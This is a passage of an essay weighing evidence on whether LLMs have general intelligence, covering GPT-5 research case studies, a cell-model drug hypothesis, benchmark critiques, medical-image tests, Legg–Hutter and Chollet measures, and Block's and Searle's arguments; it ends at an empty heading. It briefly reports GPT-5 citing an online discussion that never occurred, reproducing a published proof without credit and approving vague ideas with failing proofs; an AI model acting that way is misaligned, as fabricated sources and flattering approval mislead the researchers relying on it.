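Experts strongly preferred the human writing until the researchers built a special model for each author. Even before that, general readers thought the ordinary chatbots wrote slightly better, though they hardly agreed with one another about which excerpts were good. Chakrabarty and colleagues also mention a *New York Times* quiz in which 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

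The comparison with experts was not quite equal, because the prompt gave the human writers 20 sample excerpts, while each fine-tuned model had trained on everything published by the author it was imitating. The prompt also described in detail what happened in a real passage by that author, so neither side had to invent much. The results show that LLMs can write good short passages, which counts towards competence in creative tasks, but not that they can think of a story worth telling or sustain it for 300 pages.

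### Research with GPT-5

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) collects case studies by OpenAI staff and outside scientists. The paper describes the contributions as "modest in scope but profound in implication". Case studies can't give a success rate, and several authors work for OpenAI, which sells the model, but the individual cases are detailed enough to judge.

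Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI tested GPT-5 Pro on a question too recent to be in its training data. Gradient descent is a method for finding the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. The question was how long the steps can be if each drop in height is to be no bigger than the one before. Let η be the step size and L a measure of how sharply the slope can change. The first version of a human paper had proved that η ≤ 1/L is small enough and that anything above 1.75/L can be too big. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro this version and asked for a better bound. After about 17 minutes it proved that η ≤ 1.5/L is enough. Its proof arrives at

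Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁ ≥ (3/(2L) − η) ‖Δₖ‖²,

where Dₖ is the drop at step k and Δₖ is the change in slope. When η is at most 3/(2L), the right-hand side can't be negative, so the drops never grow.

Bubeck checked the proof and confirmed that the model had not searched the web. The human researchers had meanwhile gone further and reached the best possible bound, 1.75/L, by a different argument. Bubeck estimates that GPT-5's improvement would have taken some experts a few hours and most experts a few days.

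In another case, the physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole. The model wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. Lupsasca then asked about the same equation in flat space, which is an easier problem. After solving it, the model found the black-hole symmetries in 18 minutes. They matched his own results, which the model had not seen. But Lupsasca knew which easier problem to try first, so his question gave the model a considerable hint.

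The immunologist Derya Unutmaz reports that GPT-5 Pro correctly predicted a result that his laboratory had already found but not published, so the model can't have read the answer. It predicted that briefly exposing immune cells to a certain sugar-like compound while turning them into a cancer therapy would make them better at killing cancer cells.

A case about error-correcting codes shows that recall can look like discovery. Two computer scientists asked GPT-5 for a lower bound that had interested them for years. It made several false arguments, one citing an online discussion that never took place, and then gave an elegant, correct proof. They later learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published exactly the same proof. The model had apparently reproduced it without citing it.

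OpenAI had made a similar mistake in public a month earlier. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks these problems, explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Finding the papers was still useful. Bubeck and colleagues describe one solution that reviewers had overlooked because it was in a brief side comment and most of the work was in an older paper in German. They also report four new mathematical results, which the human authors verified.

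Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, gives the most careful assessment in the collection. GPT-5 found a proof that he thinks saved him one to three hours, and it quickly identified why some of his ideas could not work. When he offered vaguer ideas, it tended to approve them and supply proofs that failed. As of November 2025, he had not yet seen an LLM make a decisive contribution, and he did not expect one to produce the main idea for solving a difficult problem.

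### A drug hypothesis

The biological example concerns C2S-Scale, a 27-billion-parameter model that researchers from Google and Yale built by adapting one of Google's Gemma language models to single-cell data. Rizvi and colleagues describe it in *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis*. The immune system often fails to notice a tumour because its cells display too few protein fragments on their surface. The researchers wanted a drug that would increase this display, but only where a low level of interferon, an immune signal, was already present.

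Particle.news' *Google and Yale Release 27B-Parameter Cell AI* reports that the model screened more than 4,000 drugs in two simulated settings, one with immune activity and one without, and picked out silmitasertib. The team then tested the drug on a type of human cell that was not in the training data. Google's *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* says that the drug alone had no effect, interferon alone had a modest one, and the two together increased the display by roughly 50 per cent.

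The experiment could have proved this prediction wrong. According to Digital Health Insights, nobody had linked the drug to this effect before, and the team's smaller models could not detect it. But people chose the question, designed the screen and did the experiment. The model only ranked candidates, which specialised software has long done in drug research. The result comes from cells in a dish, and other laboratories still need to repeat it.

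### Learning a pattern from examples

A croupier has two dice, one fair and one loaded, and sometimes swaps them under the table. To predict the next roll well, a player who sees only the rolls has to estimate how the loaded die behaves, how often the croupier swaps and which die he is probably using now. Statisticians call this a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random with fixed probabilities and what you observe depends on that state.

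Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, generated sequences of this kind under 234 different settings. They gave the sequences to freely available Qwen and Llama models, without training the models on the task, and had them predict the next symbol. For comparison, they used the Viterbi algorithm, which they supplied with the true probabilities but not the hidden state behind each symbol.

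The LLMs' accuracy came close to Viterbi's when the sequences were fairly predictable and the hidden state changed quickly. It improved more slowly, or stayed lower, when the sequences were very random or the state changed slowly. In the paper's comparisons, the LLMs also beat standard statistical methods that had to learn from the same data.

The researchers then tested the LLM on records of real animals. In one experiment, mice chose between left and right after a visual cue. Once the LLM had seen more than 1,000 trials, it predicted their choices with 86.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.2 per cent for a model that neuroscientists had designed for the task. In another experiment, rats had no cue and the chances of a reward kept drifting. The LLM improved only slightly with more data in that experiment and did much worse than a specialised model.

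A model can't have memorised sequences that a computer has just generated at random, so this result is good evidence against the view that LLMs only recall their training text. It is less clear how much the models infer about the hidden state. Dai and colleagues show that when the state changes quickly, someone who knew the true probabilities could predict almost as well as Viterbi from the last symbol alone. Continuing a sequence is also what LLMs are trained to do.

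### From code to reasoning

The study of code addresses transfer, or whether learning one thing improves performance at another. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, compared two models with 2.6 billion parameters each. One was trained on 100 gigabytes of text, and the other on a similar amount of text plus about 50 gigabytes of Python code. The model trained with code scored higher on all four reasoning tests that did not involve programming: 40.90 per cent against 36.36 in logic, 28.70 against 27.00 in law, 46.06 against 45.93 in science and 36.12 against 32.24 in analogies.

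These gains are small, and the one in logic may be a single extra right answer. Every logic score in the paper is a multiple of 1/22, which suggests a test of 22 questions, on which 36.36 per cent is eight right answers and 40.90 is nine. The second model also saw more data in total, so the improvement may not be due to code in particular. When Ma and colleagues added code at a later stage of training, the smaller model's scores rose in logic and law but fell in science and analogies. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that training on code improves reasoning, though it may well do so in today's much larger models.

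### Expert and superhuman mathematics in October 2026

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reached the gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems have known answers. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI moved on to harder questions because scores on its existing mathematics benchmarks were too close to the top to be informative.

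On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, or roughly eleven for every family. An average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science, and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis.

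If the main claims are correct, Gowers's assessment is out of date and AI has reached the Comment's superhuman level in at least one subject. But so far there has been little independent checking:

- **Errors.** Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others.
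- **Computer checks.** About 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Lean can't tell whether a result is new or important, and people still have to confirm that the formal statement says what the original problem says.
- **Expert review.** An independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but, as International Business Times reports, has not endorsed the findings. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician who read one paper on a favourite problem found it unintelligible.
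- **How the model did it.** OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but it has not published the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT advises treating this as unverified until others can use the model.

The last point matters because a long prompt could contain the main idea. A similar dispute surrounds OpenAI's claim in September to have solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. Information Age reports that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accuse OpenAI of using their data and ideas, and that OpenAI denies it.

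Three withdrawals are not enough reason to dismiss the whole release. A proof that passes Lean is valid however badly the paper is written, and even a few dozen new solutions to serious open problems would be far more than almost any individual mathematician could produce. Mathematicians will need months to establish whether the release contains that many, and whether the famous problems are among those solved.

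### Which results should surprise a sceptic

A result is strong evidence against a view if that view made the result unlikely. People deny that LLMs have general intelligence for different reasons, so they should find different results surprising.

The view that LLMs only recombine text they have seen is very hard to defend given the 1.5/L bound, the good predictions on freshly generated random sequences, Unutmaz's unpublished result, and any theorem from October that turns out to be both correct and new. An LLM that only recombined text could still be expected to imitate a bored teenager, copy a novelist after training on all his books, or reproduce Alon's proof.

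Someone else may accept all this but argue that a system can be brilliant at many things without being generally intelligent, as chess programs are brilliant at chess. Success in mathematics won't persuade them, because developers can check mathematical answers automatically and so train a model heavily on them. One system that did everything in this section would be more persuasive, but the evidence comes from at least seven: GPT-4.5 with a persona, GPT-4o in 30 specialised versions, GPT-5, the cell model, some small open models, the code model from 2023 and OpenAI's unreleased mathematician. A current general-purpose model could probably do most of these tasks, but none of the studies tested that. Both the drug prediction and the approval of expert readers required a specially trained model.

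## The case that test scores do not show general competence

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answered Chen and colleagues in a short letter, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), in the same volume of *Nature*, and in a longer essay that gives their evidence. Quattrociocchi is a computer scientist in Rome, Capraro studies human behaviour in Milan, and Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has founded an AI company.

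Critics argue that high benchmark scores do not show general intelligence, though they agree that a generally intelligent system would presumably score well. They say AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions. Benchmarks mostly measure narrow skills, and developers can train for them. The critics add that a person and a program may reach the same verdict through very different processes.

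### When a high score is weak evidence

A benchmark removes most of a task's real-life context so that every system faces the same well-defined problem. Critics think this makes it hard to tell general ability from familiarity with a pattern. They also say that as the financial stakes have risen, developers have more often trained models on the benchmarks themselves, or on artificial data that closely resembles them.

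The critics don't put this as a calculation, but it helps to do so. By Bayes' rule, a high score multiplies the odds that a system has general competence by

P(high score | general competence) / P(high score | no general competence).

Suppose a system with general competence would get a high score 95 per cent of the time, and a system without it 10 per cent of the time. A high score then multiplies the odds that a system has general competence by 9.5. If training for the test raises the 10 per cent to 80 per cent, a high score multiplies those odds by only about 1.2.

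Chen and colleagues could answer that weak evidence accumulates. Twenty results of this kind would together multiply the odds by about 31 if they were independent. But a developer can prepare one model for all twenty tests, in which case the last few high scores add very little evidence to the earlier ones. I think this is the best version of the critics' argument, because it doesn't assume that LLMs are unintelligent, only that a system without general competence could have got the same scores.

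The critics give the Turing test as their example of a test that is easy to game. They mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and so had an excuse for not knowing much. GPT-4.5 had a similar excuse when it posed as a shy 19-year-old.

### Reward in every computable environment

For the original meaning of AGI, the critics rely on a definition by Shane Legg, who had suggested the term to Goertzel, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turn this into a formula:

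Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

- **π** is the agent. It is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
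- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

As a toy case, suppose that only three environments exist. The program lengths and rewards below are invented.

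| Environment | K | Weight | Reward for a board-game specialist | Reward for a general learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the one button that pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Alternate between two buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Win a board game | 6 | 1/64 | 1 | 0.1 |

The specialist scores 1/64, or about 0.016. The learner scores 0.2 + 0.075 + 0.0016, or about 0.277, which is almost 18 times as much even though it nearly always loses the board game. Legg and Hutter make the same point about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which they rank below a very simple program that just records which actions have worked. They also observe that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reprogrammed it.

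The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those numbers for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter think 10 is the intelligent choice, so their measure should favour agents that expect simple patterns. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights have odd effects. In the toy case, a learner that went from losing the board game to always winning it would gain only 0.014. Anything as complicated as practising medicine would get almost no weight.

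This definition helps the critics in one way. Nobody can compute K exactly, so a practical test can only try the agent in a finite sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) accept in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building such a test is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter compare the problem with defining randomness. If we called a sequence random whenever it passed a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, an LLM trained for a fixed set of benchmarks could score well on them without being generally competent.

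But the definition does not support the rest of the critics' case. Legg and Hutter explicitly place no limits on an agent's internal workings, so two agents that behave identically get the same score however they reach their decisions. They also don't set a human threshold. They suspect that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is specialised for our own senses. Nobody knows what the human level is on this scale, so we can't use the definition to show that LLMs fall short of it.

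### How quickly a system learns

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a different measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor guide to intelligence, because a developer can buy as much skill as she likes with built-in knowledge or training data. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Much simplified, his formula averages this quantity over a range of tasks:

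(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalising is difficult when the test requires a solution well beyond anything the training made obvious. Prior knowledge is the relevant knowledge the system had at the start, and experience is the information it received while learning the task.

Suppose two players become equally good at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million. They would do equally well in a tournament, but the first would score far higher on Chollet's measure, provided she hadn't started with more relevant knowledge.

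This conflicts with the Comment's reply about learning, which is that a chess master who needed ten years to learn plays as well as one who needed a single year. That is true of chess, but if both masters took up a new game, the faster learner would probably do better, and general intelligence is supposed to help with new games. So learning efficiency seems to matter for predicting how well a system will do at new tasks, even if it makes no difference to how well the system does what it has already learnt.

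An LLM's training is less clear to classify. If all the text it has read counts as experience, LLMs look extremely inefficient. If the text counts as prior knowledge, roughly like what evolution built into a child's brain, an LLM that learns a new task from three examples has used very little experience, though Chollet's formula still lowers its score for the prior knowledge. In practice, Chollet addressed this by creating puzzles that need only basic ideas such as objects and counting, so that neither people nor machines gain much from what they have read. The ARC-AGI benchmarks grew out of those puzzles.

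### Medical exams without the pictures

The critics' main evidence that high scores can mislead comes from medicine. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft tested six models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each question pairs a short description of a case with one or more images, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. The researchers then removed or altered parts of the questions. The table gives the results for GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the study.

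| Questions and change | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 743 from NEJM, image removed | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| 1,141 from JAMA, image removed | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| 175 that need the image, image removed | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| The same 175 with the image, options reordered | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| The same 175 with the image, all four wrong options replaced by irrelevant ones | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| 40 with the image swapped for one that fits a wrong option | 83.3% | 51.7% |

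The JAMA result mostly reflects a fault in the test. GPT-5 hardly needed the images, and the doctors who reviewed the benchmark agreed that the text alone is enough for most of its questions. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can read a scan. Psychologists would say the benchmark has poor construct validity as a test of reading images, meaning it doesn't measure the ability it is supposed to.

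The 175 questions are more revealing, because doctors had agreed that nobody could answer them without the image. Guessing would give 20 per cent, but GPT-5 got 37.7 per cent right without it. When Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to exactly 20 per cent. So it had been using the wrong options as clues. They may have resembled the right answer, or the full set of options may have let the model recognise a question from its training data.

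GPT-4o got 3.4 per cent right without the images because it usually refused to answer. The benchmark counts refusals as errors, though a doctor should refuse to interpret a scan they cannot see.

The hardest test to explain away swapped the images so that a different option was correct, but kept the question and options the same. GPT-5's score fell by almost 32 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 33. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. A model that only remembered answers would have kept choosing the old one and scored close to zero, but GPT-5 chose the new one about half the time. It was evidently using the images, but less reliably than its original score of 83.3 per cent suggests.

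Some of the study's claims are too strong. Its abstract says that leading systems change their answers after trivial changes to the prompt, but reordering the answer options lowered GPT-5's score only when the image was missing. The study also lacks a human comparison. Medical students, who are taught to eliminate unlikely options, might too do better than chance without the image.

Gu and colleagues also compared models at a task closer to a radiologist's job, writing reports on chest X-rays. On a composite measure of report quality, GPT-5 scored 0.628, slightly below GPT-4o's 0.670, while a specialised medical system called MedVERSA scored 1.103. GPT-5 had beaten GPT-4o on all five question-answering benchmarks in the study, so its failure to do better at writing reports is a small but direct example of what the critics allege.

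### Judging the news

The critics' evidence about judgement comes from *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which Quattrociocchi co-wrote. The researchers first asked six LLMs to classify 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable from their homepage text. They compared the answers with those of NewsGuard, whose expert staff rate news sites against published criteria. The models identified between 85 and 97 per cent of the unreliable sites, but they also classified some reliable sites as unreliable. Llama 4 Maverick made this mistake most often, with 35 per cent of the reliable sites.

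The models' ratings agreed with NewsGuard's even when they had little to read. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, Gemini scored 0.86 when given a site's homepage and 0.78 when given only its web address. It is therefore hard to tell from the study whether the ratings came from a site's content or from its reputation in the models' training data.

In the second part, 50 Italian volunteers with no training in fact-checking followed the same procedure as a group of LLM agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each side picked and ranked five of six criteria, then looked at a site's homepage and up to two articles and decided whether the site was reliable. The comparison covers 27 Italian sites.

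The agents identified every unreliable site but again rejected many reliable ones. The volunteers' verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. Both groups put factual accuracy first. The agents also considered whether a site disclosed who owns and funds it, as professional fact-checkers do, while the volunteers often put ownership last and gave more weight to emotional language and the quality of the writing.

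Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe this study differently in their essay. They write that the LLMs often matched the human evaluators' classifications, but that people often withheld firm judgement when the evidence was poor, while the models remained confident. In fact, the agents rejected 77 per cent of the sites that the volunteers trusted. The volunteers had to answer yes or no, and the main article reports neither withheld judgements nor a comparison of confidence, so it doesn't support the second claim.

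The study shows that people and LLMs chose different criteria, but not that only the people were really judging. Loru and colleagues say that the volunteers' emphasis on accuracy probably came from reasoning about content, whereas the models' came from associations between words. They inferred this from rankings, keywords and earlier research, without observing either process. An essay in Scientific American on similar experiments goes further and says that the models' reasons bear no resemblance to human reasoning. That claim needs evidence about what happens inside the model, which its stated criteria can't provide.

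Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that human and machine judgement differ in seven ways: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and value. They conclude that LLMs complete patterns and do not form beliefs. If they are right about causal reasoning and metacognition, the differences should show up in LLMs' behaviour, for example as wrong predictions about what an action will cause or as misplaced confidence. Researchers can therefore test those two claims without looking inside the model.

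The essay's other example is a 1964 experiment in which psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds could then sort photographs they had never seen. The critics say, reasonably, that this doesn't show abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond the task. But we can tell that pigeons lack human-level intelligence without knowing how their brains work, because they fail at almost everything else we might ask of them. The example is therefore a better argument for testing a wide range of abilities than for looking at mechanisms.

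### A doubt that always retreats

Chen and colleagues' general reply to sceptics is that a hypothesis is not a compelling scientific theory if its supporters respond to each success by predicting failure just beyond what LLMs can already do. For example, a sceptic might say first that LLMs can't hold a conversation, then that they can't pass a medical exam, then that they can't prove a new theorem. If the sceptic's theory is unchanged after LLMs do all three, it never really predicted that they would fail.

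The complaint that the critics' view can't be tested is partly fair. They do name abilities that AI could turn out to have or lack, including reliable generalisation to new problems, transfer between subjects and resistance to systematic failure. But they don't say how reliable a system would have to be, so they can cite any remaining error as evidence that general intelligence is still missing. A prediction such as "no LLM released before 2028 will lose fewer than ten points when someone swaps the images" would answer the complaint, because it could be proved wrong.

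The other reply is that people also fail in unfamiliar conditions. In the news study, fifty adults did no better than chance at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) asked people and three LLMs, including GPT-5.2, to rate the logic of the same comments on news headlines. Some comments carried a label saying whether a human or an AI had written them, and these labels biased the people's judgements of fallacies more than the models'.

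But these results don't show that people and LLMs are *equally* robust. Kasparov would play worse under new rules too, but he would still be good at chess. The relevant measure is how far an LLM's performance drops when conditions change, compared with the drop for a person who started at the same level. Neither of the critics' two main studies measured this, so neither can show whether LLMs are more fragile than people.

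### What 2026 results have overtaken

The critics' account of AI mathematics is the most outdated part of their case. They write that LLMs have produced correct proofs only for isolated open problems, and that some problems on Erdős's list are unsolved because few people have worked on them. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they add that these proofs mostly come from searching and recombining known techniques. If even a small part of OpenAI's October release holds up, "isolated" is no longer accurate. If the release's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is correct, lack of attention to the problem can't explain that success, because many people have worked on it. Mathematicians still have to judge how new the techniques are.

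The essay also says that LLMs depend heavily on people to set up their tasks and to evaluate and correct their work. Much of this would be out of date if nearly every paper in the October release really came from a single prompt, as OpenAI claims. The critics also cite studies on jobs and productivity, but these date from 2023 to 2025, so they can't measure the effects of later models.

None of the models in the news or medical studies is still among the strongest, so we can't infer from their scores how a current model would do, though Gu and colleagues found that newer models improved modestly even under the harder conditions. The argument about training for tests still applies, because developers can train newer models for tests too. Repeating the swapped-image test on a current model, with doctors answering the same questions, would be more informative than another high exam score.

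## The case that it matters how the answers are produced

Some critics think that no amount of testing could settle whether a system is intelligent, because an unintelligent system might give the same answers. They want to know how a system produces its answers as well as how good those answers are.

### A machine that stores every conversation

The standard example comes from the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, which describes an imaginary machine that looks up its side of a conversation. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that someone could type in an hour and keeps those in which one party always replies sensibly. When an interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine searches for conversations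 that begin with A, B and C, and so on. To keep the machine's personality consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

This machine always has a sensible reply, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". When it makes a clever pun, it is repeating one that a programmer thought of and stored. Block compares it to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only copying each one's moves against the other.

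Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing behind it, a view he calls psychologism. He claims only that some kinds of processing are too simple to count as intelligent, not that the processing has to resemble ours. He thinks that if we traded with Martians, read their journals and enjoyed their films, then discovered that their psychology worked quite differently from ours, it would be crude chauvinism to decide that they had never been intelligent.

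Block argues that if designers give a machine ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence is its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents helped to produce it. He is answering a worry about intelligent machines in general, but a similar one applies to LLMs, which might also seem to just echo the people who wrote their training text. So whether an LLM is only echoing them depends on how much it retrieves and how much it works out.

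### How big the table would be

Suppose a conversation is 500 tokens long, about a page, and each token is one of 50,000 word pieces. The number of possible sequences is

50,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10^(500 × 4.699) ≈ 10^2349.

Block himself estimates 10^1500 for an hour's conversation, because he counts only sentences that make sense. Both figures are far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

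An LLM with a trillion weights of 16 bits each stores about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Most of the 10^2349 sequences are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^1000 needs a sensible reply, there are more than 10^1335 such sequences for every stored bit. Defenders of LLMs conclude that a system this small must be extracting structure from its training data, meaning regularities that cover many cases at once. A rule for addition, for example, takes up little space and covers sums that nobody has written down.

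This seems right, but it doesn't establish how deep the structure is. A model can also save space by learning that exam questions phrased a certain way usually have a long correct answer.

Some AI researchers have tried to build the point about size into the definition of intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, held that the task of intelligence is to stop the number of possibilities from exploding. The philosopher Daniel Dennett therefore suggested to Block that a system is intelligent if it responds sensibly and avoids such an explosion. Block replies that this concedes his point, because the added condition is about what happens inside the system. He also thinks the condition is unclear. If a system must avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, because our methods may only postpone it. If postponing it is enough, a cleverly compressed table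 might qualify in a short test.

Block then describes a machine that works out what you would type by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. It solves the same equations at each step, so it need not face a combinatorial explosion. He thinks this machine isn't intelligent either, but admits he has only sketched an argument. The example is much less convincing than the table, since the calculation would include everything your brain does when you think. We are confident that the table isn't intelligent because its processing is so simple. Block says the table lacks the necessary "richness" and wishes he could say more about what richness is.

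Tim Maudlin, who used a similar table against the Comment, thinks the table's size doesn't matter. He is right about the concept of intelligence, but the table can't show that actual LLMs are unintelligent, because none of them works like the table.

### What we already know about the system

Chen and colleagues infer that LLMs are intelligent because intelligence would best explain their behaviour. Maudlin's better argument, from his comments at Daily Nous, is that any such inference has to take account of everything we know. When a person answers well, we know that she has a human brain and, usually, that she isn't reading from a phone. With an LLM, we know that engineers built it and that it never grew up or went to school.

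Maudlin compares this to buying fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that something in a grocery store grew on a plant, but it would not be enough if you knew that many people had been making things that look like fruit. He denies that this is prejudice against other kinds of mind, because he would find the inference more plausible for a silicon-based alien that had evolved.

How a system produces its answers does affect what they show about its intelligence, but we can also test it on tasks that are hard to do by imitation alone. Training on human text makes fluent sentences likely whether or not a system is intelligent, so fluency is weak evidence of intelligence. Such training is much less likely to lead an unintelligent system to a correct proof of something nobody had proved. Knowing how LLMs were built should therefore make us discount some of their successes much more than others.

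Maudlin would not accept this way of settling the matter. When another commenter asked whether any performance could convince him, he answered that output alone could not, and that a system has to produce its output in a way "appropriately similar" to ours. But he also says that we don't understand how we do it. If so, nobody can yet show that LLMs do it differently in the ways that matter. We just can't assume that they do it similarly, as we can with other people, whose brains are like ours.

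Vannacci thinks we know enough to reject the symmetry between minds and LLMs, which he calls fictitious. He argues that our concept of intelligence comes from human intelligence, a natural phenomenon, and that we have no rival to intelligence as an explanation of human behaviour. LLM behaviour does have another explanation, token prediction, even if the network's complexity makes it hard to trace how it produced a particular output. Vannacci accepts that AGI is possible in principle, but only behaviour that token prediction cannot fully explain would persuade him that it had been achieved.

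It is hard to see how any machine could meet this condition. If engineers built an exact electronic copy of a human brain, its circuits would fully account for its behaviour, so by Vannacci's test nobody could establish that it was intelligent. The same behaviour can also have two true explanations. A chess program moves its queen both because certain transistors switched and because a bishop was threatening the queen. "Token prediction" describes what the first stage of training rewards. It explains why the weights are useful, much as natural selection explains why eyes are useful, but doesn't describe what the weights compute.

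Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, objects to the tests. In Tech Policy Press he argues that engineers designed LLMs to fool people who judge minds by behaviour, and that using the same tests to build and evaluate a system is circular. If an LLM passes the bar exam, he would say only that it behaves *as if* it knows the law. In *What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, he proposes calling LLMs "language engines".

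The charge of circularity fits the stage of training in which people rate a model's replies, because a reply can earn a good rating by sounding right. It fits much less well when a computer checks each step of a proof. Salvaggio accepts that "as if" makes little difference to code, which either runs or doesn't. He thinks it matters more when a model writes about police brutality, since it has never felt a baton in its back. But many historians who write intelligently about police brutality have never felt one either. His example is about experience, which a system might lack and still be intelligent.

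Edward Feser's comparison with gold and pyrite, in his reply to the Comment, resembles an idea that Block takes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Something can pass all the usual tests for belonging to a natural kind, yet scientists can find that it doesn't belong because its underlying nature is different. Block uses this idea to answer the complaint that he is changing the meaning of "intelligent". Feser also says that LLMs lack abstract concepts and the ability to reason with them. That makes his view partly testable, provided he would accept a machine state as a concept if it functioned in the right way.

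### The Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room, published in 1980, is the best-known argument that running a program is not enough for understanding. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions written in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules, copies out other characters and passes them back. His answers are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but he understands none of it. A computer also handles symbols by their form alone, so Searle concluded that no computer understands Chinese merely by running the right program.

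Searle's argument applies to more systems than Block's, because the rule book may contain any program, including a compact one that reasons step by step. Showing that LLMs are far too small to be lookup tables therefore doesn't answer it.

The usual reply is that Searle is only the processor, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do everything in his head and still not understand a word. Defenders of the reply can say that his head would then contain a second system, which understands Chinese although he doesn't. It isn't obvious which side has the better argument. But a man with a book is a poor guide to a modern LLM, because at one multiplication a second he would need more than 30,000 years to produce each token from a network with a trillion weights.

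Block takes a middle position. He thinks some systems with a person shuffling symbols inside them are intelligent, while others are not, because the causal relations among their states don't mirror the relations among our mental states. On this view, whether the Chinese room is intelligent depends on what the rules make the system do.

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) sees no scientific reason why AI should fail, because nobody has shown that any essential part of cognition is uncomputable. This doesn't refute Searle, who was willing to suppose that a program could reproduce everything a Chinese speaker writes, but denied that doing so amounts to understanding.

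### Parrots and world models

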